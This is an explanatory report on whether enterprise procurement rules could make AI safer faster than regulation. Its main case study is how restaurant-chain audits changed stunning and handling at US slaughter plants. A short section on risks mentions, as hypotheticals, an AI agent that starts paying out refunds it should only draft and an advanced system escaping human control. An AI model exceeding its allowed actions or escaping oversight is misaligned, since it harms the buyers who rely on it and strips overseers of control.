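# Can enterprise procurement requirements drive AI safety faster than regulation?

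## What is a procurement requirement, and how does it differ from a regulation?

A procurement requirement is a condition that a supplier must meet before a buyer will sign or renew a contract. For example, a bank might tell the supplier of its AI customer-service system to pass a safety audit by June or lose the account. The bank can do this without a new law because no supplier has a right to its business.

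A regulation is a rule that a public authority makes and enforces on everyone it covers. Most discussion of how to make AI safer concerns regulation, but buyers have also changed how their suppliers behave. After restaurant chains began auditing American slaughter plants in 1999, the treatment of the animals improved within a year. The question is whether companies that buy AI could influence AI developers, the firms that train the models, in the same way and sooner than lawmakers can. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) lists procurement, insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence among the ways that markets can govern AI alongside regulation. It does not claim that markets alone can protect society.

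### From the buyer's rule to the end of the contract

The buyer starts by writing the rule. For example, JPMorgan Chase told its AI suppliers in a one-page letter, *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws* (2026), to design their systems so that people do not mistake the systems for humans. The bank also asked for human oversight, record keeping, a way to watermark or disclose AI-generated content, and CE marking, which is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European rules. The letter contains no test or penalty. Those are in the bank's general terms, such as its *Supplier Code of Conduct*, in which the bank reserves the right to audit a supplier and, where necessary, to end the relationship.

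The supplier then has to show that it complies. The easiest way is attestation, a signed statement that no outsider checks, but even that can be hard to get. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes a public agency that was comparing bids for AI translation software. One supplier refused to share its accuracy figure, saying it was proprietary. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 150 state and local agencies, has written a standard fact sheet to address this problem. The supplier describes its training data and reports performance and bias figures, and a contract clause requires it to keep the sheet accurate. This makes bids easier to compare, though the agency still relies on figures it hasn't verified.

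An audit goes further, because an auditor looks at evidence. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, sorts audits by who carries them out. Take a café that buys its bread from a bakery:

- If the baker inspects her own kitchen, that is an internal audit.
- If the café owner visits the kitchen, that is a buyer audit.
- If an independent food-safety firm inspects it, that is a third-party audit.

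The auditor also has to decide what to check. An input measure is a check on equipment, policies or paperwork that should lead to good bread, such as a cleaning schedule, though a bakery with an excellent schedule can still produce mouldy bread. An outcome measure is a count of what happened, such as the number of mouldy loaves in every hundred delivered.

Most of the rules in JPMorgan Chase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) are input measures, such as requiring suppliers to have a documented risk programme and a documented process for handling incidents. A few rules require suppliers to track numbers, such as how long they take to fix security flaws and what percentage of critical flaws they fix within the agreed time. These are close to outcome measures, although they track repairs and a bank presumably cares more about break-ins. The 2025 changes also don't set a percentage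 that suppliers must reach. Without such a pass mark, called a critical limit, the buyer has to decide case by case what is good enough.

After the audit, the buyer scores the result. Walmart does this when it checks working conditions, rather than AI, at the factories that make its goods. Under Walmart's *Audits, Certifications and Testing*, suppliers that need an audit must schedule it with an approved programme and submit the completed report. Walmart then checks that the report is valid, gives it a colour rating and tells the supplier what to do next. Depending on their risk category, some new factories need a green or yellow rating before they can start, while others need only an orange.

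Outside auditors did about 16,700 of these audits in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Supply Chain Dive. About 37% of the factories complied fully and nearly half mostly complied. About 13% of the audits raised serious concerns, and about 0.5% of suppliers received ratings bad enough to justify suspending or ending production. Between 2021 and 2025, Walmart stopped doing business with 19 suppliers over serious violations. Such a small number could mean that the threat works and suppliers fix their problems in time, or that Walmart rarely carries it out.

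The last step is the contract. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve issued with two other US bank regulators, describes the whole cycle from a bank's side: planning, investigating the supplier, negotiating, monitoring and termination. A contract often gives the bank a right to audit and obliges the supplier to fix what the audit finds. A good one also defines default and gives the supplier a chance to remedy it before the bank leaves. For AI, the law firm Pinsent Masons advises financial firms to widen their audit rights so that they can inspect a supplier's data pipelines and confirm that customer data has not been incorporated into any model.

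If the supplier fails and does not improve, the buyer can remove it from the list of approved suppliers (delisting), but does not have to. The regulators accept that some suppliers will refuse site visits or withhold information, and that a bank may have little bargaining power. In that case, the bank might monitor the supplier more closely, find another one, do the work itself or negotiate jointly with other buyers. It might also accept the remaining risk and sign the contract.

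### How a regulation differs

| | Procurement requirement | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | The buyer, alone or with other buyers | A legislature or a public agency |
| Whom it binds | Suppliers that want the contract | Everyone the law covers |
| Who checks | The supplier, the buyer or an outside firm | A public authority, or an outside firm that the law allows |
| What the penalty is | A lost sale, a compulsory repair or delisting | A fine, an order to stop, sometimes prosecution |
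| Who can appeal | The supplier, as far as the contract allows | The regulated firm, usually through the courts |

The largest difference between a procurement requirement and a regulation is whom it binds. A developer that does not want the contract can ignore the procurement requirement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which works on the most advanced AI but does not prioritize selling to businesses. The paper also raises the possibility that some developers see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. A law can apply to such firms whether or not they have customers, and the EU AI Act assigns duties to firms all along the supply chain, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

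But a contract can cover things that public rules leave out. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) reports that on 17 April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of the models they use. The OCC, one of those regulators, said the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. A bank worried about AI agents can still put a clause about them in its next contract.

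Appeals also work differently. The Federal Reserve advises banks to consider a process for resolving disputes with suppliers, and to check whether the contract requires arbitration or a particular court. Such a process helps a supplier that has a contract, but one that a private buyer never picked generally has nothing to appeal. A customer who got bad advice from the bank's chatbot usually can't appeal under the bank's contract with its supplier either, because the customer never signed it.

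The two kinds of rule also overlap. JPMorgan Chase wrote its letter because it relies on its suppliers' systems to meet its own duties under AI laws, so its purchasing passes those laws' requirements on to suppliers. Governments are also buyers. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, has drafted a clause that would make AI governance a condition of selling AI to federal agencies, according to Compliance Week's *GSA’s draft AI clause turns governance into a contractual mandate*. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells calls this approach "regulation by contract" and argues, in work that Jotwell reviews, that public buyers are badly placed to act as regulators because they have to turn broad principles such as fairness and safety into contract terms that someone can apply. Private buyers who want "safe AI" have the same problem.

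### The AI supply chain

The bank's supplier usually did not train the model inside its product. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One company trains a large language model. A second company, the app maker, fine-tunes the model by training it further on specialised data from two hospitals. A clinic then buys the app, which affects patients through what it writes in their records.

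The chain can have more links than that. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as developers, and places hosting services such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure between these developers and the firms that adapt their models.

This matters for procurement because the clinic's contract is with the app maker. Suppose the app invents drug doses because of a flaw in the original model. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a firm further down the chain may be unable to undo what happened further up, and may have to change its model supplier to get the behaviour it wants. They compare combined AI components to a blended soup, unlike Lego bricks, which can be taken apart. It may therefore be hard to tell whose contribution caused the invented dose.

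Knowledge is also split along the chain. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use the models. The firms that deploy them are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they do the customising in the settings where harm occurs.

Buyers can try to use contracts to bind their vendors' suppliers. JPMorgan Chase's *Minimum Control Requirements* (2022) also apply to any subcontractor with access to the bank's confidential information or systems. They would presumably cover a model developer if the bank's confidential data passed through the developer's servers. But the bank has no direct relationship with that developer, and the Federal Reserve warns that this reduces a bank's control.

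### Failures that hurt the buyer and failures that hurt others

"AI safety" covers very different problems, and a buyer has a reason to care about only some of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. For procurement, it is more useful to sort risks by who gets hurt.

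Some failures hurt the buyer, and may hurt its customers too. The system gives wrong answers, leaks confidential data, or acts beyond its instructions, as when an AI agent that should only draft refunds starts paying them out. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that false information and flawed code can leave the user with legal liability or financial losses.

Other failures mostly hurt people who are neither the buyer nor the supplier, such as when a criminal uses the same model for fraud or a cyberattack, or an advanced system escapes human control. This harm is an externality. The usual risk categories do not neatly separate these failures from those that mostly hurt the buyer or supplier. Loss of control and a wrong answer both count as malfunctions, but a bank has a much weaker commercial reason to pay for preventing loss of control.

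Tomei and colleagues give a formula for what an AI purchase is worth to a company that dislikes risk:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, and E(X) is the average return the company expects. σ(X) measures how widely the return might vary, and λ measures how much the company minds this. Suppose a bank expects to gain $10 million from an AI system, with σ at $4 million and λ at 0.5. The system is worth 10 − (0.5 × 4) = $8 million to the bank. If an audit halves the variation by catching wrong answers, the value rises to $9 million, so the bank should be willing to pay up to $1 million for the audit.

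If a different audit made the model harder for criminals to misuse against strangers, it would change neither E(X) nor σ(X), so on this formula it would be worth nothing to the bank. Tomei and colleagues state that E(X) leaves out externalities unless someone adds them. The law could do that by making companies pay for more of the harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that clearer ownership of AI risks would give businesses a financial reason to prefer audited models, but it does not expect government purchasing rules, however strict, to deal fully with the risks of the most capable AI.

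### What "faster" means

Whether procurement requirements are faster than regulation depends on the date used to compare them. Four dates matter for any rule: when someone announces it, when it becomes binding, when someone checks compliance, and when behaviour measurably changes.

A buyer may announce a procurement requirement long before it takes effect or anyone checks compliance. California's governor signed an order on AI purchasing on 30 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* reports that the order gave state agencies 120 days to roll out certification requirements for vendors. Among private buyers, Walmart will not require every factory in one risk category to submit an audit until its 2028 fiscal year. JPMorgan Chase's letter to AI suppliers, dated 24 February 2026, set no date for checking whether they had done what it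 asked.

The last of the four dates matters most, because the other three can pass without making anyone safer. A supplier can sign the contract, pass its audit and carry on as before. The last date is also the hardest to establish, because someone has to measure behaviour both before and after the rule. Supply Chain Dive reports that Walmart opened 754 cases about possible breaches of its supplier standards in fiscal 2026, down 35% from 1,163 the year before. Suppliers may have behaved better, or fewer people may have complained. To find out which, someone would have to inspect comparable factories in both years, using the same checklist.

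## How did restaurant audits change American slaughter plants?

Meat packing is one of the few industries in which someone counted the same things before and after large buyers imposed a rule. Temple Grandin, an animal scientist at Colorado State University who designs handling equipment for slaughter plants, did most of the counting. She also wrote the scoring system, trained the restaurant chains' auditors and advised the chains, so she had a stake in the result. Almost all the published figures come from her, but most are simple counts, such as how many cattle out of a hundred needed a second shot, and are therefore less open to bias.

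### The 1996 survey

American beef plants usually stun cattle with a captive-bolt gun, which uses a blank cartridge or compressed air to drive a retractable steel bolt into the animal's skull. A good shot immediately makes the animal insensible (unconscious and unable to feel pain). Workers then hoist it onto an overhead rail and bleed it. If the bolt lands in the wrong place or without enough force, the animal may still be conscious and needs a second shot.

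In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) hired Grandin to survey slaughter plants and recommend better ways to ensure humane handling. Grandin (1997) visited 24 plants in ten states. To avoid favouring plants she knew, she chose cities by rolling dice in front of a notary and visited 16 plants near them. The other eight had asked her to come for other reasons. All 24 knew when she was coming, so she probably saw them at their best. The sample may also have included too few very large beef plants.

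Eleven of the plants used captive-bolt guns on cattle or calves, and only four stunned at least 95% of the animals with one shot. One of the four was a veal plant, which Grandin's later papers leave out, so they give the 1996 result as 3 plants out of 10. Those ten plants stunned an average of 89.5% of their cattle with one shot, and the lowest rate was 80%.

The seven plants that fell short did so for mostly mundane reasons. Four had not maintained their guns, two had guns that were hard to aim, and one had a floor so slippery that the cattle kept moving. One gun was so heavy and badly balanced that Grandin was not strong enough to operate it, and the large man who used it had a swelling on his hand from the effort.

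The plants did much better at keeping conscious animals off the rail. Among more than 1,000 cattle and calves, Grandin saw one that seemed fully conscious after hoisting, and a worker shot it immediately. The larger problem was how many first shots failed, along with rough handling beforehand. In two plants, 8% and 12% of the cattle fell down. In another, 32% mooed or bellowed, mainly because workers used electric prods too much.

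### How a voluntary guideline became a condition of sale

The American Meat Institute, the meat packers' trade association, then asked Grandin to write a guideline with measurable criteria, which she finished in 1997. *Meat Industry Recommended Animal Handling Guidelines* (Grandin, 2026), written with the association's welfare committee, recounts that the institute saw the 1997 guideline as a voluntary tool that companies could use to check themselves. An updated version (Grandin, 1999) advised plants to check themselves at least once a week, scoring animals at both the start and the end of a shift to find out whether tired workers did worse.

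The limits were strict, considering that a trade association published them. Grandin explains in *How to Work with Large Meat Buyers to Improve Animal Welfare* that the industry accepted them because it did not realise major buyers would adopt them.

Meanwhile, McDonald's had sued two British activists for libel over a leaflet that accused it of cruelty to animals, among other things. According to Grandin, this case, known as McLibel, forced the company to examine animal welfare, which it had treated as a nuisance for its public relations or legal department. She took executives from McDonald's and other restaurant companies on their first visits to farms and slaughter plants. One senior McDonald's executive saw a half-dead, emaciated dairy cow that was going to be made into the company's hamburgers, and Grandin says that was when animal welfare became real to the company.

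McDonald's (2003) credits Grandin with suggesting the audits, which began at American beef and pork plants in 1999. Wendy's followed in 2000 and Burger King in 2001, according to *Maintenance of good animal welfare standards in beef slaughter plants* (Grandin, 2005), but *Developing measures to audit welfare of cattle and pigs at slaughter* dates the Wendy's audits to 1999.

At first, the restaurant chains ran the audits themselves. The food-safety auditors they already sent to the plants began scoring animal welfare during the same one-day visit. Grandin trained each auditor at three or more plants. She also joined the McDonald's auditors at 26 plants in 1999 (Grandin, 2006, *Progress and Challenges in Animal Handling and Slaughter in the U.S.*), so a large part of the first year's data comes from visits she attended.

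Grandin spent years keeping the standard the same across the chains because she thought the industry would resist more, and find it harder to comply, if each customer had its own rules. With a shared standard, a plant could make one set of changes and satisfy several buyers.

### The five measures

To pass, a plant had to meet a critical limit on each of five outcome measures. The table gives the limits for cattle during the restaurant audits and the current limits from *Animal Welfare Audit* (Grandin, 2026), which Grandin wrote with the trade association's welfare committee.

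| Measure | Limit in the restaurant audits | Limit in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle stunned with one shot | At least 95% | At least 96% |
| Cattle insensible before hoisting | 100% | 100% |
| Cattle that vocalise (moo or bellow) | At most 3%, or 5% if a device holds the head | At most 5% |
| Cattle that fall | At most 1% | At most 3% |
| Cattle moved with an electric prod | At most 25% | At most 25% |

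Not all the limits have become stricter. Under the current rules, a plant where 2% of the cattle fall loses points but does not fail on that measure, whereas in 2010 the same score meant a second audit. Auditors now count vocalising only inside the stunning box or restrainer, where they can see which animal made the noise. Early auditors also counted it in the chute leading to the box, so the old and new vocalising scores are not directly comparable.

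Some acts fail a plant outright, however good its other scores are. Grandin lists five:

- beating an animal
- dragging an animal that cannot walk
- deliberately driving animals over one that has fallen
- deliberately slamming a gate on an animal
- poking a prod or another object into a sensitive part of the body

The auditor usually watches 100 animals and scores each one yes or no on each measure, such as whether the first shot worked. A cow that moos five times counts once. In the early audits, any touch with an electric prod counted, because auditors could not easily tell whether the current was on. In plants that handled 100 or fewer cattle an hour, auditors watched 50 animals or one hour of production, since they also had to finish a food-safety audit that day.

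Numerical scoring replaced words such as "adequate" and "proper", which people interpret differently. Grandin writes that unclear guidelines had led to lawsuits and to fights with suppliers over what the guidelines meant. A plant manager can dispute a judgment that handling was improper much more easily than a count showing that 11 cattle out of 100 needed a second shot.

Grandin modelled the system on HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), a food-safety method in which a company monitors a few points where it can catch many problems. A missed shot, for example, can result from a worn gun, a damp cartridge, an untrained worker, a slippery floor or an animal just shocked with a prod. The auditor doesn't need a separate check for each, because a low score shows that something is wrong and the plant then has to find the cause.

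Vocalising works in the same way, if cattle moo in response to what happens to them. Grandin tested this by watching 1,125 cattle in six plants. Of the 112 that vocalised, all but two did so when something unpleasant happened, such as a shock, a slip, a missed shot or too much pressure from a restraint. The measure doesn't work for every species. Sheep call to each other while walking quietly, and the Grandin (1999) guideline describes sheep that stayed silent when they balked and had to be pushed.

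The guideline lets workers use an electric prod on up to a quarter of the animals. Grandin explains that the limit is this generous because some workers, to get a good prod score, beat stubborn animals instead of shocking them, which was worse for the animals.

A count of 100 animals is enough to identify a bad plant but too small to settle close cases. If each shot is independent, a plant that truly stuns 90% of its cattle with one shot has only about a 6% chance of scoring the 95 needed to pass an audit. A plant with a true rate of 98% would pass about 98% of the time, but one with a true rate of exactly 95% would fail almost four audits in ten. Real shots are not fully independent, since a worn gun can miss several times in a row, so luck probably matters somewhat more than in this calculation.

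The passing scores came partly from Grandin's experience and partly from the data. She advises buyers to collect baseline scores first, then set the initial limit at about the level that the best quarter of suppliers already reach. This makes the limit demanding but achievable, since some competitors already meet it. It also means that a low initial pass rate is partly a result of how the limit was set.

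### Results from 1996 to 2003

Grandin compared the 1996 survey with the first and fifth years of the restaurant audits:

| | 1996 | 1999 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stunning: plants scored** | 10 | 41 | 50 |
| Average share of cattle stunned with one shot | 89.5% | 96.2% | 98.6% |
| Score of the worst plant | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| Plants that passed | 30% | 90% | 98% |
| **Vocalising: plants scored** | 6 | 41 | 50 |
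| Average share of cattle that vocalised | 8% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Score of the worst plant | 32% | 17% | 6% |
| Plants that passed | 33% | 71% | 86% |

The 30% in the first column is a share of plants, but some press reports have given it as a share of animals. Seven of the ten plants stunned between 80% and 91% of their cattle on the first attempt, but *Assessing the state of the cattle slaughter industry*, an otherwise careful news report from the American Veterinary Medical Association, described them as unable to do so.

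In 1996, 3 of 10 plants passed. With so small a sample, the true pass rate among American beef plants could plausibly have been anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In 1999, 37 of 41 plants passed, and the lowest plausible rate was about 77%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. It is harder to establish whether the audits caused it, partly because Grandin did not compare the same set of plants and has no figures for 1997 or 1998.

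The change within 1999 is less clear. Grandin (2000), in *Effect of animal welfare audits of slaughter plants*, reports that 17 of 22 plants (77%) stunned more than 95% of their cattle with one shot in the first six months. Over the whole year, 90% of plants stunned at least 95% with one shot. That looks like rapid improvement, although the slightly different cut-offs may explain part of the difference. But the share of plants that met the vocalising limit was higher in the first six months (86%) than over the whole year (71%).

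The yearly stunning averages between 1999 and 2003 are also uncertain. Grandin's 2005 paper gives 98.9% for 2000, 97.4% for 2001 and 96.7% for 2002, but it repeats the same numbers as averages for plants with different line speeds, which suggests a copying error. *2000 McDonald's Audits of Stunning and Handling* gives 97.87% for 2000. All of these averages are well above the 1996 level, but they can't show whether stunning got slightly better or worse from one year to the next.

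Plants dropping out of the audits may also have raised the average scores. The auditors visited 66 different beef plants between 1999 and 2002, but not every plant every year, because some closed, some had scheduling problems, and some lost their place on an approved supplier list. When a bad plant leaves the list, the average score rises even if no other plant has changed and the bad plant treats its cattle no better.

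The share of animals still partly conscious on the rail changed little because it was already low. In 1996, it was about one in 1,000 when workers hoisted them, compared with one in 2,837 young cattle in 2003. From 1999 to 2002, plants failed on this measure in 9 of 266 audits, each time because of a single animal. So the main improvement in stunning was that fewer cattle needed a second shot.

Progress on electric prods was slower and less steady. These are Grandin's figures for beef plants:

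| | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of cattle moved with a prod | 28.6% | 19.9% | 17.1% | 21.3% |
| Plants that met the limit | 76% | 67% | 76% | 82% |

Plants differed widely in how often they used prods. Over the four years, they prodded an average of 17.2% of their cattle, but the median was only 6%, because many plants hardly used prods while a few used them on most of their cattle. Workers prodded 29% of cows and bulls but only 15% of younger cattle raised for beef. The auditors had the impression that old dairy cows balked more often.

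Prod use improved more slowly than stunning, possibly because it is harder to fix. A plant can fix much of its stunning problem by servicing a few stun guns, but to use prods less, it has to get every handler to work differently all day and remove whatever makes the animals stop. Grandin did not test this explanation. By 2003, 90% of beef plants met the prod limit. The share of pork plants that met it was 79% in both 2000 and 2003.

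### Why the plants changed

According to Grandin, the plants did not take the audits seriously at first. After McDonald's removed a very large beef plant from its list of approved suppliers in 1999, managers began to treat animal welfare as a priority, and many set up their own internal audits.

McDonald's could credibly threaten plants that failed its audits because it bought beef from about 90% of the large and medium-sized plants in the country. A supplier that failed could lose the company's business for 30 or 60 days, or permanently. AVMA reported that permanent removal could cost a larger supplier millions of dollars a year.

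McDonald's did not need to delist many plants, because the others could see what had happened to the first. It also did not have to drop every plant that failed. Grandin recommends giving new plants a second chance, because they often fail their first audit when their staff do not know what to expect. In 2002, four new beef plants joined the restaurant audits and three failed. One of them stunned only 19% of its cattle with one shot. Its gun was broken, its operator was untrained, and its staff did not know what the audit involved.

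When a plant kept failing, its manager was often the cause. Over the first four years, four plants replaced their managers after failed audits, and Grandin reports that the problems at those plants then disappeared. Replacing the manager was harder at small family firms, where the manager might be an owner. Grandin found that such plants were either very good or very bad.

The repairs were cheap at most plants. Grandin writes that after the first McDonald's audits, only 3 of 75 beef and pork plants had to install expensive equipment to pass. Her 2006 paper gives 2 of 74: a beef plant that needed a new curved chute and restrainer, and a pork plant that needed another gas-stunning machine because workers were using an electric prod to force three pigs into compartments designed for two.

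The other plants mostly repaired or adjusted what they had. Many started a documented maintenance programme for their stunning guns. In 1999, only one manufacturer sold a test stand that measures how fast a gun's bolt travels. By the time of Grandin's 2005 paper, plants could buy one for each of the four common types of gun. Almost all the beef plants put a non-slip surface in the stunning box. Floor repairs of this kind usually cost between $200 and $3,000.

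Other repairs dealt with things that frighten cattle. Cattle may refuse to walk into a dark entrance or towards a reflection, a dangling chain, a draught or a person standing ahead of them. When they stop, workers use the prod. Plants therefore moved lamps, put up screens, silenced hissing air valves and tied back chains. To find these problems, someone often had to get into the chute and look from the animal's height.

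Grandin measured what some of these changes did:

- One plant added a non-slip floor, a light, rubber stops on the gates and a small hole in the stunning box door so that each animal could see the one ahead. The share of cattle stunned with one shot rose from 93% to 97%, and prod use fell from 31% to 7%.
- Another plant stopped air from blowing towards the cattle at the restrainer entrance. Vocalising fell from 4.5% to 1%.
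- A third plant put a lamp at a dark restrainer entrance. Vocalising fell from 8% to zero.
- At a fourth, workers reduced the pressure of a device that held the animal's head, and vocalising fell from 23% to zero.

These examples show how a small fault could affect a large share of the cattle, and how a manager could use the score to check whether a repair had helped. Grandin chose them, and there were no comparison plants, so the examples don't show how well the average repair worked.

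Grandin had estimated in her 1996 survey that most of these repairs would cost less than $1,000, and that gentler handling would pay some of this back through less bruising and better meat. She says the plants had not made the repairs earlier because managers were not paying attention. She had found that about half of the plants that bought new handling equipment did not operate it correctly, and that workers who had learned to handle animals gently often drifted back to rough methods without noticing. She calls this "bad becoming normal". A weekly count made the drift visible, and the risk of losing McDonald's as a customer gave managers a reason to stop it.

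### The 2010 results and after

By 2010, two major restaurant companies were using outside firms to audit their suppliers. *2010 Restaurant Animal Welfare and Humane Slaughter Audits* (Grandin, 2011) reports the results for 32 beef plants. Two had no stunning scores, one because it was a kosher plant, which does not stun, and the other because its data was missing. The remaining 30 all stunned at least 95% of their cattle with one shot, and 23 of them reached 99% or 100%.

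The other measures had improved too. No conscious animal reached the rail at any of the 32 plants, and at 30 of them no cattle fell. At 26 plants, workers used prods on at most 5% of the cattle, and the highest figure was 16%, well under the limit. Only two plants missed a limit, one because 5% of its cattle vocalised and the other because 2% fell. Both had to write a corrective action letter and go through another audit.

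These scores all come from audited plants, so they can't show how cattle fared elsewhere. In her report on the 2000 audits, Grandin warned that the market was splitting in two, with higher standards at plants that a large customer was checking. In *Auditing animal welfare and making practical improvements*, Grandin (2012) credits the improvement to both the restaurant audits and stricter enforcement by USDA veterinary inspectors.

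The scoring system has since spread beyond restaurants. The Meat Institute (2026), as the trade association is now called, wants every member that handles live animals to pass third-party audits by 2030. USDA runs similar audits at plants that supply the beef, pork or lamb it buys. These plants must meet its handling requirements, and its auditors usually watch 100 animals per audit.

Between October 2024 and September 2025, USDA auditors observed 7,508 animals of all species and recorded no missed stuns. In the next six months, they recorded one among 4,183. Some of these animals came from plants that stun with carbon dioxide, where auditors do not score missed stuns. Even so, the rate was far below the 2003 average for cattle, which was about 14 missed stuns per 1,000 animals scored. Plants may have become much better at stunning since then, or they may take more care while an auditor is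 watching.

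## Did the audits cause the improvement, and did they beat the law?

Grandin's figures show that American beef plants stunned cattle much better in 1999 than in 1996, but they don't show why. She had no control group of plants where someone measured stunning but the restaurant chains didn't intervene. She may have sampled worse plants in 1996 than in 1999, the plants may have been improving anyway, or federal inspectors may have become stricter.

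### Different plants, mostly the same observer

Plant size could explain part of the improvement, because the 10 cattle plants behind the 1996 average probably included too few very large ones. In Grandin's 1996 survey, plants that handled more than 100 cattle an hour missed 7% to 8% of first shots, while slower plants missed 10% to 11%. If all 41 plants in 1999 had been that fast, size could explain up to 3 points of the fall from 10.5% to 3.8%, but the faster plants would still have cut their misses by about half. The type of cattle mattered less. In 1996, plants that killed old cows missed an average of 10.7%, and those that killed young beef cattle missed 10.3%.

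The improvement may have been larger than it looked, because Grandin left bulls out of the 1996 scores and later auditors may have counted them. Bulls have heavy skulls and are harder to stun. Grandin watched 17 of them in two plants, and 4 needed a second shot.

The other worry is that Grandin had a stake in the result. She did 27 of the 41 beef audits in 1999, according to *Welfare of cattle during slaughter and the prevention of nonambulatory (downer) cattle* (Grandin, 2001). The two years are easier to compare because the same person did most of the counting, but any bias of hers could affect the results for both.

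There is some evidence that Grandin reported results even when they were unfavourable to her. She designed the centre-track restrainer, a conveyor that holds cattle while a worker stuns them. According to her 2005 paper, plants that used it stunned 97.1% of cattle with one shot, against 97.2% in plants with ordinary stunning boxes. They used electric prods on 16% of their cattle, against 10% in the other plants.

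Grandin's later summaries are less careful than her surveys. She wrote in the 2001 paper that every beef plant in 1996 used prods on a high percentage of its cattle, but her survey report describes three beef plants where 90% of the animals went in without being prodded. Her chapter for meat buyers gives the best stunning score in 1996 as 95%, although one cattle plant in the survey missed none. Both errors make the 1996 results look worse than they were. They don't affect the average of 10.5%, which anyone can recalculate from the scores she listed for each plant.

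### What a pass mark does to the numbers

The share of plants that passed the audit rose from 30% to 90%, but only about 7 more cattle in every 100 were stunned properly with the first shot.

The share of plants that pass depends heavily on where the pass mark is. This table applies four different marks to the scores in Grandin's 1996 survey and her 2001 paper:

| Pass mark for one-shot stunning | Plants that would pass in 1996 | Plants that would pass in 1999 |
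|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 95% or 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 95% |
| 95% (the real limit) | 30% | 90% |
| 99% | 10% | 37% |

With a pass mark of 85%, the same shots would have looked like almost no progress. In 1996, half of the plants scored between 85% and 89%, so each needed to gain only 6 to 10 points to go from a clear failure to a pass.

The average miss rate, which doesn't depend on the pass mark, fell by nearly two-thirds. With that drop, a plant that kills 250 cattle an hour would fire about 10 second shots an hour instead of about 26. That is a large improvement, though smaller than "30% to 90%" suggests.

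### Changes that began before the audits

Most of the rise in the pass rate had already happened when the auditors arrived, since 77% of the plants scored above 95% in the first six months. Some plants may have made repairs because they had heard that McDonald's was coming, in which case the audits still caused those repairs. But the trade association's voluntary guideline had been in place since 1997, and some plants may have acted on it.

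At least one plant improved with no restaurant involved. It stunned 85% of its cattle with one shot when Grandin surveyed it. It then added a handle to its gun, fitted a longer bolt and improved its maintenance, and its score rose above 99%. She reported this in January 1997, two years before the first McDonald's audit.

Advice alone could also change how workers handled animals, at least while the adviser was there. At the two beef and two pork plants that used prods most, Grandin briefly showed the workers how to move smaller groups and told them to prod only animals that refused to move. The share of animals prodded in the stunning chute fell from 63% to 16%, and the slaughter line stayed full.

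A second survey took place between Grandin's two sets of figures. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of USDA that inspects slaughter plants, sent reviewers to 61 plants in July and August 1997. Most of the captive-bolt guns they saw worked on 90% to 100% of animals, according to FSIS's *Special Survey on Humane Slaughter and Ante-Mortem Inspection* (1998). Only 4 of Grandin's 10 cattle plants had reached 90% the year before. FSIS had deliberately included plants it was worried about, which should have lowered the scores.

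Plants may therefore have improved before any restaurant audited them, or the FSIS reviewers may have been more lenient than Grandin. FSIS was partly checking its own inspectors' work, so it had a reason to find that things were going well. The two surveys are also hard to compare, because a plant that stunned 91% of its cattle with one shot would fall within the range FSIS reported but fail a restaurant audit.

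### Evidence that the audits mattered

Several plants with problems improved after McDonald's temporarily suspended them, according to Grandin's 2001 paper. Some of this could be luck, because a plant that fails narrowly after a few unlucky shots will usually do better next time even if it changes nothing. But if Grandin's account is right, managers across the industry began to take animal welfare seriously after McDonald's dropped a large plant, and luck can't explain that.

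The four beef plants that joined the audits in 2002 serve as a rough comparison group. Three of them failed, and one, which scored 19% on stunning, did far worse than any plant in the 1996 survey. If the guideline, better guns or stricter inspectors had improved the whole industry, these newcomers should have done about as well as the plants the chains were already auditing.

Four plants is a very small sample, though, and failing an audit wasn't rare. In 2002, 18% of the audited plants missed the limit on electric prods alone. Grandin does not give the share of established plants that failed on at least one measure, but if it was 30%, which is a guess, at least three of four similar newcomers would fail by chance about 8% of the time. The newcomers may also have been unusual plants. The one that scored 19% shows how bad a plant outside the system could be in 2002, but not how common such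 plants were.

USDA's humane-slaughter veterinarians told Grandin that many of the problems they saw were in smaller plants that the restaurants never audited, and she heard the same in phone calls from plants the veterinarians had inspected. Her paper gives no counts for these smaller plants. Slower plants had already done worse in 1996, before the restaurant audits began. Crediting the audits would require evidence that the gap between large and small plants grew after 1999, and these reports can't show that.

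Stricter federal enforcement probably did not cause the early improvement, because most of it came later. FSIS reminded its staff and all slaughter plants about the humane-handling rules in January 2001. Congress also provided extra money that year, and the new veterinarians were at work in every FSIS district by March 2002. By then, the audited plants had been scoring well for three years. FSIS did have some plants correct problems after its 1997 survey, but this was a much smaller effort.

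The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked meat industry associations what had changed. They credited pressure from fast-food customers and the industry's own audits, according to GAO's *Humane Methods of Slaughter Act* (2004). The associations may well have preferred to credit customers rather than their regulator, but they were also well placed to know why their members had acted.

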